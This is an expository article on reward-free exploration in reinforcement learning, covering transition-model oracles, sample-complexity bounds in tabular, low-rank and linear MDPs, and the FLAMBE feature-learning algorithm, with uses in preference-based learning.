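# Reward-free exploration in low-rank and linear Markov decision processes, and its use in learning from preferences

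## What does reward-free exploration promise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner makes a sequence of decisions in an environment it does not yet understand, observes what happens, and looks for a way of acting that earns a high total reward. It normally receives rewards as it acts. In reward-free exploration, the learner explores without rewards and is told what counts as success only afterwards. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues gave the setting its present form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The hope is that one round of exploration will be enough for every task that might follow.

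Suppose a delivery robot's owners let it drive around an unfamiliar office building for a week before telling it its job, which might be carrying the post or something nobody has thought of yet. During that week the robot can learn where each command takes it and that the lift sometimes stops on the wrong floor, but not what it will be rewarded for.

### Episodes, policies and values

The standard model of such a building is a Markov decision process (MDP). A state s is a situation the robot can be in (here, its position), and an action a is a command such as "forward". The robot acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon, and returns to a starting position after each episode. If it takes action a in state s at step h, it lands in the next state s′ with transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s,a). These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones,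 which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from the current state and step. A trajectory is the record of one episode.

A reward function attaches a number rₕ(s,a), usually between 0 and 1, to taking action a in state s at step h. The value V(π) of a policy is the total reward it earns per episode on average, and the value function is the same average counted from a particular state and step to the end. There is another way to compute V(π), on which Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, build their algorithm. Let ρₕ(s,a) be the probability that a robot following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Then

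V(π) = Σ ρₕ(s,a) · rₕ(s,a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. If the robot is in the post room at step 20 with probability 0.6, and the reward is 1 for being there at that moment and 0 otherwise, the policy is worth 0.6. The formula keeps the environment and the task apart: ρ depends on the building and the policy, r only on the owners. A learner that can work out ρ for every policy has done its homework before Monday.

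### Exploration, then planning

In the exploration phase, the learner chooses a policy for each episode, runs it and stores the trajectory. In the planning phase, the learner receives a reward function and must return a policy using only the stored trajectories. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value. Jin and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness of exploration, the learner can return an ε-optimal policy for every reward function simultaneously. The guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary studies the data before choosing the reward, which makes it much stronger than a guarantee for a single reward fixed in advance.

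Reward-agnostic exploration is a milder version of reward-free exploration. In Ridel and Cohen's definition, the later reward comes from a predetermined class whose size is at most polynomial in |S|, A and H (the numbers of states, actions and steps), which reduces the necessary exploration by a factor of |S|. Papers on learning from human preferences use "reward-agnostic" more loosely, to describe any data the learner collects before it gets feedback.

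Papers also scale rewards differently. Jin and colleagues allow a reward of 1 at every step, so values run up to H, whereas *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) caps the total reward at 1. An error of 0.1 is a tighter target when values run up to H, so anyone comparing the two papers' results has to convert them to the same scale first.

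### What the learner comes away with

Papers that use the term "reward-free" differ in what they deliver. Some deliver only a near-optimal policy for any later reward. In practice, the learner keeps stored experience and a planning routine. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the output as a dataset or a set of policies for later planning. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), the exploration algorithm returns a mapping from rewards to policies. Given a reward, the learner computes a policy by least squares on the stored data, without having to compute transition probabilities explicitly.

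Others return a transition model P̂, an estimate of P that is accurate wherever a policy is at all likely to take the robot. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) calls this goal system identification. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a model can often be used for new tasks without new interaction or returning to the original data.

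Another possible guarantee is a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach every state. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) requires that, for each state, some policy in the set reaches it with probability within ε of the highest any policy can achieve. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) uses a relative version for large state spaces, in which some policy in the cover must reach each state with at least a fixed fraction α of the highest achievable probability. This version excludes states that are very hard to reach.

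An accurate transition model P̂ gives the learner a near-optimal policy for every reward, because the learner plans as if P̂ were the true model and small errors in P̂ cause small errors in value.

When the states are few enough to list, near-optimal policies for every reward give a policy cover. Suppose the reward is 1 for being in the boiler room at step 15 and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is then its probability of being there at step 15, so an ε-optimal policy achieves a probability within ε of the maximum. Doing this for each state and step produces a set of policies that form a cover. Jin and colleagues construct these one-state rewards during the exploration phase and run an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm on each.

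A policy cover gives the learner a way to reach states, but the learner still has to collect data there. With few states, it can run the cover, count how often each action led from each state to each next state, and so estimate P. With very many states, counting is impractical. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) points to a method that turns covers for every step into a near-optimal policy by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the last step. Mhammedi and colleagues state that, in their setting, this requires fresh trajectories from the cover and a class of functions rich enough to contain the value functions for the reward in question. The policy's shortfall then shrinks like one over the square root of the amount of fresh data, down to a floor that comes from the states the cover leaves out.

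It is less clear whether a transition model can be recovered from near-optimal policies. Jin and colleagues state that they cannot show a direct reduction. They consider a single state from which each action leads, with nearly equal probability, to one of 2n states. They show that a learner that plans well there for exponentially many rewards has in effect identified the true transition probabilities from an exponentially long list of well-separated candidates. This argument relies on allowing arbitrary rewards. When rewards come from a narrow class, it no longer applies, and a learner may plan well for every one of them while knowing little about where each action leads.

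### The model oracle

Some algorithms need an accurate transition model but can leave the task of building it to another method. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines an oracle for this purpose. In this literature, an oracle is a subroutine with a guarantee and an unspecified implementation. The paper calls it a "reward-free learning oracle", but "model oracle" is more exact because it returns a model.

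The inputs are a class Π of policies, an accuracy ε′ and a failure probability δ. The oracle may interact with the environment, and it returns P̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π in Π and every step h,

E[ ‖P̂ₕ(· | sₕ,aₕ) − Pₕ(· | sₕ,aₕ)‖₁ ] ≤ ε′.

Here sₕ and aₕ are the state and action at step h when π runs in the true environment, and ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance, the sum over next states of the absolute difference between their two probabilities. The estimated distribution of starting states must also lie within ε′ of the true one. Agarwal and colleagues define system identification in the same way, except that they use all policies instead of Π and a single known starting state. The accuracy is written ε′ because it generally has to be much smaller than ε, the accuracy wanted for the final policy.

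The error in this guarantee is an average over the states that the policy visits. No guarantee could bound the error at each state separately, because some states may be too hard to reach. Suppose the building has a roof terrace behind a door that opens one time in a million, whatever the robot does. No practical amount of driving will show the robot what happens there, so P̂ may be completely wrong about the terrace. But the ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so the terrace adds at most two millionths to the average.

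The guarantee is still strict, because it holds for every policy in Π. For example, a robot that moves at random almost never finds a supply cupboard at the end of a long corridor, but one that heads straight for it gets there nine times in ten. If P̂ has an ℓ1 error of 0.5 in the cupboard, its average error under the policy that heads there is at least 0.45. A model can therefore meet the guarantee only if it is accurate everywhere that some policy in Π can reach reliably.

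Zhan and colleagues call the ℓ1 distance "total variation distance", but total variation is usually defined as half the ℓ1 distance. If the lift goes up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and the model has 0.6 and 0.4, the ℓ1 distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.1, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. So a model with average total variation error ε′/2 meets the oracle's requirement of ε′. This factor of two changes the constants in a sample count but not how the count grows.

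### Tabular, low-rank and linear MDPs

Whether anyone can build a model oracle depends on what the learner initially knows about the environment. Three kinds of MDP are relevant.

| | Form of the transition probabilities | What the learner starts with | What it has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | Any table of probabilities | The finite lists of states and actions | Every entry of the table |
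| Low-rank MDP | Inner product ⟨φₕ(s,a), μₕ(s′)⟩ in d dimensions | Classes of candidate functions that contain the true φₕ and μₕ | Which candidates are right |
| Linear MDP | Inner product ⟨φₕ(s,a), μₕ(s′)⟩ in d dimensions | The true φₕ, and the fact that rewards are linear in it | μₕ, with no candidates to choose from |

In a tabular MDP, the learner can treat each state as a separate case, which works for a few hundred positions. If the building has 10,000 floor tiles and the robot has four commands, the transition table for a single step has 10,000 × 4 × 10,000 entries, or 400 million.

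Low-rank structure reduces how many numbers are needed to describe the transitions. Suppose a command first sends the robot to one of 20 zones, with probabilities that depend on the command and the robot's current tile, and then to a random tile in that zone, with probabilities that depend only on the zone. Let φ(s,a) list the probabilities of the 20 zones, and let μ(s′) list, for each zone, the probability of landing on tile s′. Their inner product is the transition probability, so one million numbers replace 400 million. The general definition of low rank also allows φ and μ to have negative entries. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some low-rank MDPs of dimension proportional to n² would need a number of zones exponential in n.

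The count of a million still grows with the number of tiles, so the learner is given classes of candidates that are assumed to contain the truth. This assumption is called realizability, and in practice a class might be all neural networks of some architecture. The learner needs candidates of some kind. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for any algorithm without them, there is a two-step MDP with M states and rank 2 on which, after M/2 episodes or fewer, the algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of returning a policy whose value is 1/8 or more below the best. Mhammedi and colleagues use candidates for φ alone, but their method produces a policy cover, not a transition model.

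As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) define it in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the linear MDP has the same factorisation, but the learner knows φ. Rewards have the form ⟨φₕ(s,a), θₕ⟩ for some vector θₕ. A tabular MDP is the special case with one coordinate for each state-action pair, so d = |S|A. Agarwal and colleagues list "linear MDP" as one of the existing names for the low-rank model, but current usage, for example in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), distinguishes the two by whether the learner knows φ.

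Cheng and colleagues remark that a low-rank MDP becomes linear once φ is known. Knowing φ makes it easier to find good policies, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier to find a transition model, because the usual linear setting provides no candidates for μ. Jin and colleagues note that the transitions of a linear MDP can have infinitely many degrees of freedom for this reason. In the conference version of their paper, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) concede that their oracle, which they otherwise call mild, may be "excessively strong" for linear MDPs.

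### Why explore before asking anyone

The usual measure of efficiency is sample complexity, which is the smallest amount of data that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. In reward-free exploration, this data is counted in episodes. When people provide the feedback, the number N of human comparisons is counted as well. A comparison can be far more expensive than an episode, because a robot can run all night, while a person who judges which of two trajectories is better gets tired and has to be paid.

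Zhan and colleagues describe earlier algorithms for learning from preferences as a loop in which the robot collects trajectories, asks a person about them, and updates its estimates of both the reward and the transitions. The person has to wait for the robot in every round, and the number of questions can grow with the complexity of the building, even though the robot can learn where corridors lead without human judgment. If the robot explores first, it learns the transitions on its own and selects trajectory pairs that would be informative about any reward in the assumed class. People can then answer all the questions in one batch, in parallel. In the algorithm that Zhan and colleagues build on the model oracle, the bound on N depends on the features of the reward and not on the number of states.

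The drawback is that reward-free exploration uses episodes to prepare for tasks that may never arise. If the owners already know on the first day that the robot will carry post, learning the whole building is wasteful. In the tabular case, preparing for every possible reward takes about |S| times as many episodes as optimising a single known one.

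## Why does one accurate model serve every reward, and what does it cost?

The model oracle limits the error of P̂ at each step, but the robot's owners care about the total reward over an episode. The errors accumulate over the episode slowly enough that a single model can work for every reward.

### How errors add up over an episode

Fix a policy π and let the robot follow it twice, once in the real building and once in a simulation that runs on P̂. Write ρₕ(s) for the probability that it is in state s at step h in the building, and ρ̂ₕ(s) for the same probability in the simulation. The claim is that, for every step h,

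Σ |ρ̂ₕ(s) − ρₕ(s)| ≤ hε′,

where the sum runs over all states.

The proof is by induction on h. At step 1, the two sets of probabilities are the starting distributions, which by the definition of Zhan and colleagues lie within ε′ of each other. Now suppose that the claim holds at step h. To be in s′ at the next step, the robot must be in some state s, take some action a and land in s′. So ρₕ₊₁(s′) is the sum of ρₕ(s) π(a | s) Pₕ(s′ | s,a) over all s and a. The simulation has the same formula with hats on ρ and P. Leaving out the indices, the difference between the two splits into two parts:

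ρ̂P̂ − ρP = (ρ̂ − ρ)P̂ + ρ(P̂ − P).

The first part is error from earlier steps. Because the probabilities in P̂ sum to 1, carrying this error forward one step cannot enlarge it, so it contributes at most hε′. The second part is new error, averaged over the states that π actually visits, and the oracle bounds this average by ε′. The total is at most (h+1)ε′, which is the claim for step h+1.

Values follow directly. V(π) is the sum of visit probabilities times rewards, and π picks actions in the same way in the building and in the simulation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulated value V̂(π) therefore satisfies

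|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε′ + 2ε′ + … + Hε′ = H(H+1)ε′/2.

The induction does not involve the reward. Only the last line does, and it uses only the fact that the reward never exceeds 1, so the bound holds for all such rewards simultaneously.

Let π* be the best policy in Π for some reward, and let π̂ be the policy that looks best in the simulation. V̂(π*) is at most H(H+1)ε′/2 below V(π*). In the simulation, π̂ does at least as well as π*, and its true value V(π̂) is at most H(H+1)ε′/2 below V̂(π̂). So π̂ falls short of π* by at most H(H+1)ε′. With H = 10 and a target of ε = 0.1, ε′ must be about 0.0009.

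The last step depends on the guarantee holding for every policy in Π, because planning tends to select policies that look better in the simulation than they are. If P̂ wrongly contains a shortcut through the kitchen, the planned route will probably use it. A guarantee for a few policies fixed in advance wouldn't cover that route.

A model can give accurate values without meeting the oracle's guarantee. Suppose the robot reaches the east or the west lobby with equal probability, whatever it does, and any command then takes it to the canteen or the courtyard with probability 0.5 each. A model that gives the canteen a probability of 0.6 from the east lobby and 0.4 from the west has an ℓ1 error of 0.2 in each lobby. The errors cancel, so the model still predicts a probability of 0.5 for the canteen under every policy. It therefore gets every policy's value right for every reward, and a learner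 can use it to plan perfectly.

### Building the model when the states can be listed

Counting transitions works only for states the learner visits often enough, so Jin and colleagues first define which states it can neglect. They call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least η, and they set η = ε/(2|S|H²). Each step has at most |S| insignificant states, any policy reaches each of them with probability below η, and a mistake in one loses at most H in reward. Over H steps, the total loss is at most H · |S| · η · H = ε/2. For 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the threshold η is five in a million.

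For each state and step, the learner then maximises the one-state reward described earlier. Jin and colleagues chose the algorithm EULER (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) for this because its error shrinks when the best achievable value is small. Here that value is p, the highest probability of reaching the target. To come within p/2 of it, EULER needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/p, while an algorithm with an ordinary error bound needs a number proportional to 1/p². At p = η in the example, 1/p is 200,000 and 1/p² is 40 billion.

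The learner keeps all the policies that EULER tried and alters each one so that it picks an action uniformly at random at the target step. It pools them, and then collects N trajectories by repeatedly drawing a policy from the pool and running it for one episode. Let μₕ(s,a) be the probability that such an episode visits state s and takes action a at step h. For every significant state, every action and every policy π, Jin and colleagues prove that

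ρₕ(s,a) ≤ 2|S|AH · μₕ(s,a).

The factor |S|H comes from dividing the pool's episodes among |S|H targets, and the factor A comes from choosing the action at random. The factor 2 appears because EULER's policies reach their target, on average, at least half as often as the best policy does.

Once a reward arrives, the learner counts transitions in the data to form P̂ and hands P̂ to any planning method, such as dynamic programming. The number of trajectories this takes follows from the inequality above. At a given step, the error in value is the average of |(P̂ − P)V| over visited states, where V is the value function from the next step on. Jin and colleagues show that the average square of this quantity over the pool's own data is at most of order H²|S|/N, whatever V is. Going from the pool to an arbitrary policy multiplies it by at most 2|S|AH, which gives |S|²AH³/N. Taking the square root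 and adding up H steps gives √(H⁵|S|²A/N). This falls below ε once N is of order

H⁵|S|²A/ε².

The EULER runs add a term of order H⁷|S|⁴A/ε. It is called lower-order because it grows more slowly than the leading term as ε shrinks, but it can be the larger of the two at realistic accuracies.

### From H⁵ to H³

Later work removed two powers of H. Ridel and Cohen credit Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) with a bound of H⁴|S|²A/ε² and Ménard and colleagues (2021) with H³|S|²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen's own algorithm has the same leading term as the second bound, and its analysis makes it fairly easy to see how each power of H is removed.

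The first saving comes from covering all the steps together. Jin and colleagues run a separate search for every state and step, so only about one episode in H is devoted to any given step. Ridel and Cohen run a single online algorithm with an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where c is a constant and n is the number of times the learner has already taken that action in that state at that step. The reward falls as visits accumulate, which directs the algorithm towards less-visited states and actions. Averaging all the policies it tried gives one exploration policy that covers every step. To measure coverage for any policy π, Ridel and Cohen divide π's visit probability by the exploration policy's and add up these ratios over all states, actions and steps, leaving out the ones that are hard to reach. The sum is at most of order |S|AH, up to logarithmic factors. This bound leaves little room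 for improvement, because if π is the exploration policy, every ratio is 1 and the sum over all triples is exactly |S|AH.

The second saving concerns random variation. Jin and colleagues allow for an error at each step as if the value of the next state could swing by H every time. Large swings cannot happen at every step, because the total reward in an episode never exceeds H. The variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of that total, which is at most H², whereas H separate allowances of H² would come to H³. Ridel and Cohen use concentration inequalities of Bernstein's type, which depend on the actual variance. The squared error in value is then of order

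H² · |S| · (|S|AH/N).

H² is the variance, the last factor is the coverage, and the |S| in the middle comes from handling every reward. Setting the product equal to ε² gives N of order H³|S|²A/ε².

Meeting the oracle's guarantee with the same method takes more data. After n visits to a state and action, the transition probabilities estimated from the counts have an ℓ1 error of about √(|S|/n). With Ridel and Cohen's coverage, the average error at any one step is at most about √(|S|²AH/N) under every policy. Reducing this error to ε′, which is roughly ε/H², takes N of order H⁵|S|²A/ε². So in a tabular MDP, requiring an accurate model rather than only accurate values adds two powers of H to the bound and leaves its dependence on |S| and A unchanged.

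### The matching lower bound

When transition probabilities vary from step to step, no algorithm can improve on H³|S|²A/ε² in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved this first, in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, as a by-product of work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. Ridel and Cohen proved the same rate in February 2026 without citing the earlier paper. They describe their bound as the first tight one for this setting and as settling a conjecture by Li, Yan, Chen and Fan, which the 2024 theorem had already settled.

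Both proofs extend a construction by Jin and colleagues, who had shown that H²|S|²A/ε² episodes are necessary even when transitions are the same at every step. The construction builds on the single state with 2n nearly equally likely destinations, where learning to act well for every reward takes a number of episodes of order nA/ε². Jin and colleagues place n copies of this state at the ends of a branching tree of corridors, with n proportional to |S|. The robot can steer to any copy but visits only one per episode, so the number of episodes needed grows to order |S|²A/ε². The robot also stays at its destination until the episode ends and collects the same reward at every remaining step, so a slightly worse action loses about H times as much reward as it would if the reward were collected only once. The learner must therefore estimate the probabilities to within ε/H instead of ε, which multiplies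 the number of episodes by H².

Ridel and Cohen change the problem by letting the robot wait at the entrance before it sets off and by making the probabilities at the end of each corridor unrelated from one step to the next. A robot that arrives at step 9 therefore learns nothing about what would have happened at step 8. Their rewards give 1 for each step of waiting until a chosen departure time, and 1 more for reaching a chosen corridor end on schedule. Leaving at the wrong time lowers the total reward by at least 1, so a policy within 1/5 of optimal must leave on time with probability at least 4/5. Departure times range over the first quarter of the episode, which leaves enough steps afterwards to keep the factor H². The learner now faces H/4 unrelated copies of the old problem and can gather data on only one of them per episode, which adds the third factor of H.

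Lazzati and colleagues use the same elements, including the waiting and the tree, but treat each combination of corridor end, action and arrival step as a separate unknown distribution. There are about |S|AH of these distributions, and each needs about |S|H²/ε² visits.

Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound of order H³|S|A(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε², which grows as the failure probability δ shrinks, whereas Ridel and Cohen fix the failure probability at 1/2. But Lazzati and colleagues assume that ε is below roughly 1/256, while Ridel and Cohen allow values up to 1/5 if the horizon is long enough. Ridel and Cohen's later paper therefore adds coverage of coarser accuracies such as 0.1.

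If transitions are the same at every step, data from any step can be used to estimate them, and the number of episodes needed falls by a factor of H. Ridel and Cohen report that an algorithm by Zhang, Du and Ji (2021) needs H²|S|²A/ε² episodes in this setting, after converting its result to rewards of up to 1 per step. This matches the original lower bound of Jin and colleagues.

### Why all rewards cost more than a few

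To plan for a single known reward, the learner needs only the average value of the next state for a given action in a given state, not a detailed account of where the action leads. After it has tried the action n times in that state, its estimate of this average has an error of about H/√n. With M rewards, it needs M such averages. The chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong is at most M times the chance for a single estimate, and compensating for this multiplies n by only about log M.

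When the reward can be anything, the value function can be any list of |S| numbers between 0 and H. The number of points in a grid fine enough to approximate all such lists is exponential in |S|, so its logarithm is proportional to |S|. So n has to be about |S| times larger, and this factor of |S| is the middle factor in the formula for Ridel and Cohen's algorithm.

Lazzati and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule of thumb that a class of rewards counts as small if the natural logarithm of its size is below |S|. With 100 states, the limit is about 10⁴³ rewards. A class of a million rewards is well within it, since the logarithm of a million is about 14.

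The extra factor comes from having to serve every reward, not from the grid. In the state with 2n nearly equally likely destinations, suppose the reward is 1 at one group of destinations and 0 at the rest. The better of two actions is the one more likely to land in that group. For a single group, the learner can identify the better action with about 1/ε² trials. To do this for every possible group, it has to learn how the probability is spread over most of the destinations, which takes about n/ε² trials.

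Jin and colleagues left open whether a learner needs fewer episodes to prepare for a reward that is fixed in advance but hidden during exploration than to prepare for every possible reward. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) show in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it does, at least for small ε, with a leading term of H³|S|A/ε² episodes. Domingues and colleagues (2021) had shown that a learner needs this many episodes even for a single reward that it knows from the start. So to leading order, and up to logarithmic factors, a learner needs no more episodes when the reward is hidden until after exploration, even if it must prepare for polynomially many rewards instead of one.

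### The numbers for a small building

Take |S| = 100, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. The largest possible total reward is 10, so the policy may fall short of the best by 1% of that. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading terms are

reward-free: 10³ · 100² · 10 / 0.1² = 10¹⁰ episodes,

reward-agnostic: 10³ · 100 · 10 / 0.1² = 10⁸ episodes.

At one minute per episode, this is about 19,000 years versus 190, a factor of |S| = 100. But the lower-order terms complicate the comparison.

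| Result | Rewards covered | Leading term | Lower-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All | 10¹² | 10¹⁷ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | All | 10¹¹ | None listed |
| Ménard and colleagues | All | 10¹⁰ | None listed |
| Ridel and Cohen | All | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Li and colleagues | Small class | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Ridel and Cohen | Small class | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

The entries follow from the formulas that Ridel and Cohen list. For a small class, the lower-order term of Li and colleagues is H⁶|S|⁴A⁴/ε, which exceeds the leading term unless ε is below 10⁻¹². Ridel and Cohen reduce it to H⁴|S|²A/ε, but at ε = 0.1 this still comes to 10¹⁰, and the leading term is larger only when ε is below 1/(H|S|), or 0.001. An older reward-agnostic bound by Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), H⁵|S|A/ε², also comes to 10¹⁰ at ε = 0.1. None of these three results therefore guarantees the hundredfold saving at this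 accuracy. The lower bound of 10⁸ does not rule it out, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains when the required accuracy is low.

None of these figures can be used to predict how long a real robot would need. The reward-free theorem of Ridel and Cohen has a constant of at least 18 million, which they did not try to optimise, and the lower bounds are for buildings designed to be as hard as possible to learn. The growth with |S| is more informative. Replacing the 100 states with 10,000 floor tiles raises the reward-free count from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴, and the lower bound shows that a learner can't do much better without assuming some structure in the transition probabilities.

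## How can a transition model be learned when the features are unknown?

If a learner could work with the d-dimensional features φₕ and μₕ of a low-rank MDP instead of its states, the number of episodes it needs might depend on d and not on |S|. But it knows neither φₕ nor μₕ. It needs data from across the state space to learn them, and it can't collect that data efficiently without features that show which states are alike. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues addressed this problem with FLAMBE (Feature Learning And Model-Based Exploration), the first model oracle for low-rank MDPs, which alternates between learning features and exploring with them.

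### Why the learner needs candidates

FLAMBE takes two finite classes of candidate functions, Φ for φ and Υ for μ, and its guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true φ and μ at every step belong to these classes. The classes can be very large because the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of their sizes. With a million candidates in each class, the natural logarithm of the number of pairs is about 28.

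Agarwal and colleagues use a simple example to prove that low rank alone is not enough. Each episode starts on one of M tiles, chosen uniformly at random, and the robot has two commands. On every tile, one command leads to a charging station, where the reward is 1, and the other to a broom cupboard, where it is 0. An arbitrary bit, set separately for each tile, determines which command leads to the station. The rank is only 2, since we can let φ(s,a) be (1,0) if command a leads from tile s to the station and (0,1) if it leads to the cupboard, and let μ be (1,0) for the station and (0,1) for the cupboard.

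Knowing μ would not help the learner, because the difficulty is in learning φ. Each episode reveals the bit of one tile and nothing about the others. After M/2 episodes, a given tile remains unseen with probability at least 1/2. If coin tosses set the bits, the learner guesses wrong on half of the unseen tiles on average, so the expected fraction of all tiles on which it picks the wrong command is at least 1/4. Since this fraction lies between 0 and 1, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/8, which gives the failure probability quoted earlier.

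In this example, a robot that picks commands at random collects data as good as any, so exploration plays no part. The learner needs a way to generalise from one tile to another, which the class Φ provides. If Φ contains only 1,000 patterns of bits, 100 episodes are enough to rule out, with about 97% probability, every pattern that is wrong on more than a tenth of the tiles, however many tiles there are. A class with all possible patterns has 2ᴹ members, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to M, so a logarithmic dependence on the size of the class no longer helps.

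### Blocks, zones and negative features

Before FLAMBE, work on learning features with guarantees had concentrated on a narrower model, the block MDP, which Du and colleagues introduced. Suppose the robot's state is a camera image, and each image shows exactly one room. The room is a latent state: the robot never observes it directly, but some unknown function decodes it from the image. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) define the probability of the next image as the probability of moving from the current room to the next one, times the probability of that image in the next room. The rank is at most the number of rooms, even if there are infinitely many images.

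In a latent-variable model, the current state and action determine a distribution over latent variables, and each latent variable determines a distribution over next states. The robot no longer needs to be able to decode the room. The building with 20 zones from the first section is an example, and its zones may overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues show how much this relaxation adds. Suppose that, from a single state, one command leads to each of M destinations with equal probability, and another leads to destination i with probability proportional to i. Two latent variables, one for each command, describe this exactly. In a block MDP, the robot would first land in a block and then at a destination within it, so the ratio of probabilities between two destinations in the same block would be the same under both commands. Here, the ratio between destinations i and j is 1 under one command and i/j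 under the other, so no two destinations can share a block. A block MDP therefore needs M latent states, even though the rank is 2.

General low-rank MDPs, whose features may have negative entries, are even more expressive. The exponential gap between rank and number of zones, mentioned in the first section, comes from a construction in which each next state is one way to pair up n objects.

### The loop

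FLAMBE starts with a policy that picks every action at random. In each iteration, and for every step h, the robot follows the current exploratory policy up to step h, takes one action uniformly at random, and records the state, the action and the next state. It does this n times for each step. The learner adds the new triples to all the earlier ones for that step and selects the candidates that make them most probable:

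(φ̂ₕ, μ̂ₕ) = the pair in Φ × Υ that maximises Σ log ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩.

These pairs make up the model P̂. The learner then uses P̂ to plan new exploratory policies, without moving the robot, and begins the next iteration. After a fixed number J of iterations, it returns its latest model.

The planning routine is called the elliptical planner. For a given step, it searches for policies whose learned features point in directions that its previous policies left out. It keeps a d × d matrix Λ̂, which starts as the identity, and finds the policy with the largest expected value of

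φ̂ᵀ Λ̂⁻¹ φ̂

at that step. This quantity is an exploration bonus. If its largest expected value is at most a threshold β, the planner stops. Otherwise it adds the policy's expected φ̂φ̂ᵀ to Λ̂ and searches again.

Suppose d = 2 and some policy always produces the feature vector (1,0), whose bonus is initially 1. After the planner adds this policy once, the diagonal of Λ̂ is (2,1), so the bonus for (1,0) falls to 1/2 while the bonus for (0,1) stays at 1. After k additions, the bonus for (1,0) is 1/(k+1), so the planner soon favors policies that produce other vectors.

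The search must end because the bonuses over T rounds total at most 2d log(1 + T/d), by the elliptical potential lemma. Feature vectors have length at most 1, which limits how fast the determinant of Λ̂ can grow, and every large bonus increases it noticeably. If every round's bonus exceeds β, the number of rounds is therefore at most of order d/β, up to a logarithmic factor. The search returns a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. FLAMBE runs the planner once for each of the H steps, appends random actions, and mixes the results equally to form the next exploratory policy.

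### From likelihood to total variation

The proof first has to show that P̂ is accurate on the data the robot has collected. The usual bounds on averages don't apply to log-likelihoods, which can be arbitrarily negative when a candidate model gives almost no probability to something that then happens. Agarwal and colleagues adapt an argument from statistics that avoids this problem by taking square roots.

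Assume for the moment that the n triples are independent. Let P be the true transition probabilities and Q a wrong candidate. The learner can select Q only if Q makes the data at least as probable as P does, which means that the product of √(Q/P) over all n triples is at least 1. Each factor has the expected value

E √(Q/P) = Σ √(QP) = 1 − D²/2,

where D² = Σ (√P − √Q)² is the squared Hellinger distance, averaged over the states and actions in the data. The product therefore has the expected value (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the product reaches 1 is no larger than this. Adding up these probabilities over all |Φ||Υ| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected candidate has

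D² ≤ 2 log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / n.

The same bound holds for the squared total variation distance, which never exceeds D² (total variation here is half the ℓ1 distance). The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states. With a million candidates in each class, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 triples, the average squared error is at most about 0.0064, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.08.

In FLAMBE, the triples are not independent, because the learner chooses later policies based on earlier data. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the inequality still holds. They also say that it is easy to handle infinite classes of limited complexity. The argument still needs some limit on the candidates for μ, however, and a linear MDP does not provide one.

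### Carrying the error over to other policies

The model is now accurate where the exploratory policies go, but a model oracle has to be accurate under every policy. In the building with zones, low rank helps because once the robot is in the kitchen zone, the tile it lands on doesn't depend on how it got there. Suppose the exploratory policies land in the kitchen in a tenth of their episodes, and the model's average error over all their episodes is 0.01. The average error in the kitchen is then at most 0.1. The error is also at most 0.1 under a different policy that always heads for the kitchen and then acts at random.

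For general features, let g(s) be the model's error in state s at step h, averaged over a random action. For any policy,

E[g(sₕ)] = E[⟨φₕ₋₁(sₕ₋₁,aₕ₋₁), v⟩], where v = Σ μₕ₋₁(s) g(s).

The vector v has d entries and is the same for every policy, so the error at step h is a linear function of the true features one step earlier. The features at step h wouldn't work, because the error for a particular state and action need not be linear in them. A policy that doesn't act at random at step h has at most A times the error of one that does, since a random choice picks each action with probability 1/A. This is why the robot's last action is random when it collects data.

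Now let Λ be the sum of the expected φφᵀ over all exploratory policies so far, at step h − 1 and with the true features, plus a small multiple λ of the identity. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|⟨φ, v⟩| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √(vᵀΛv).
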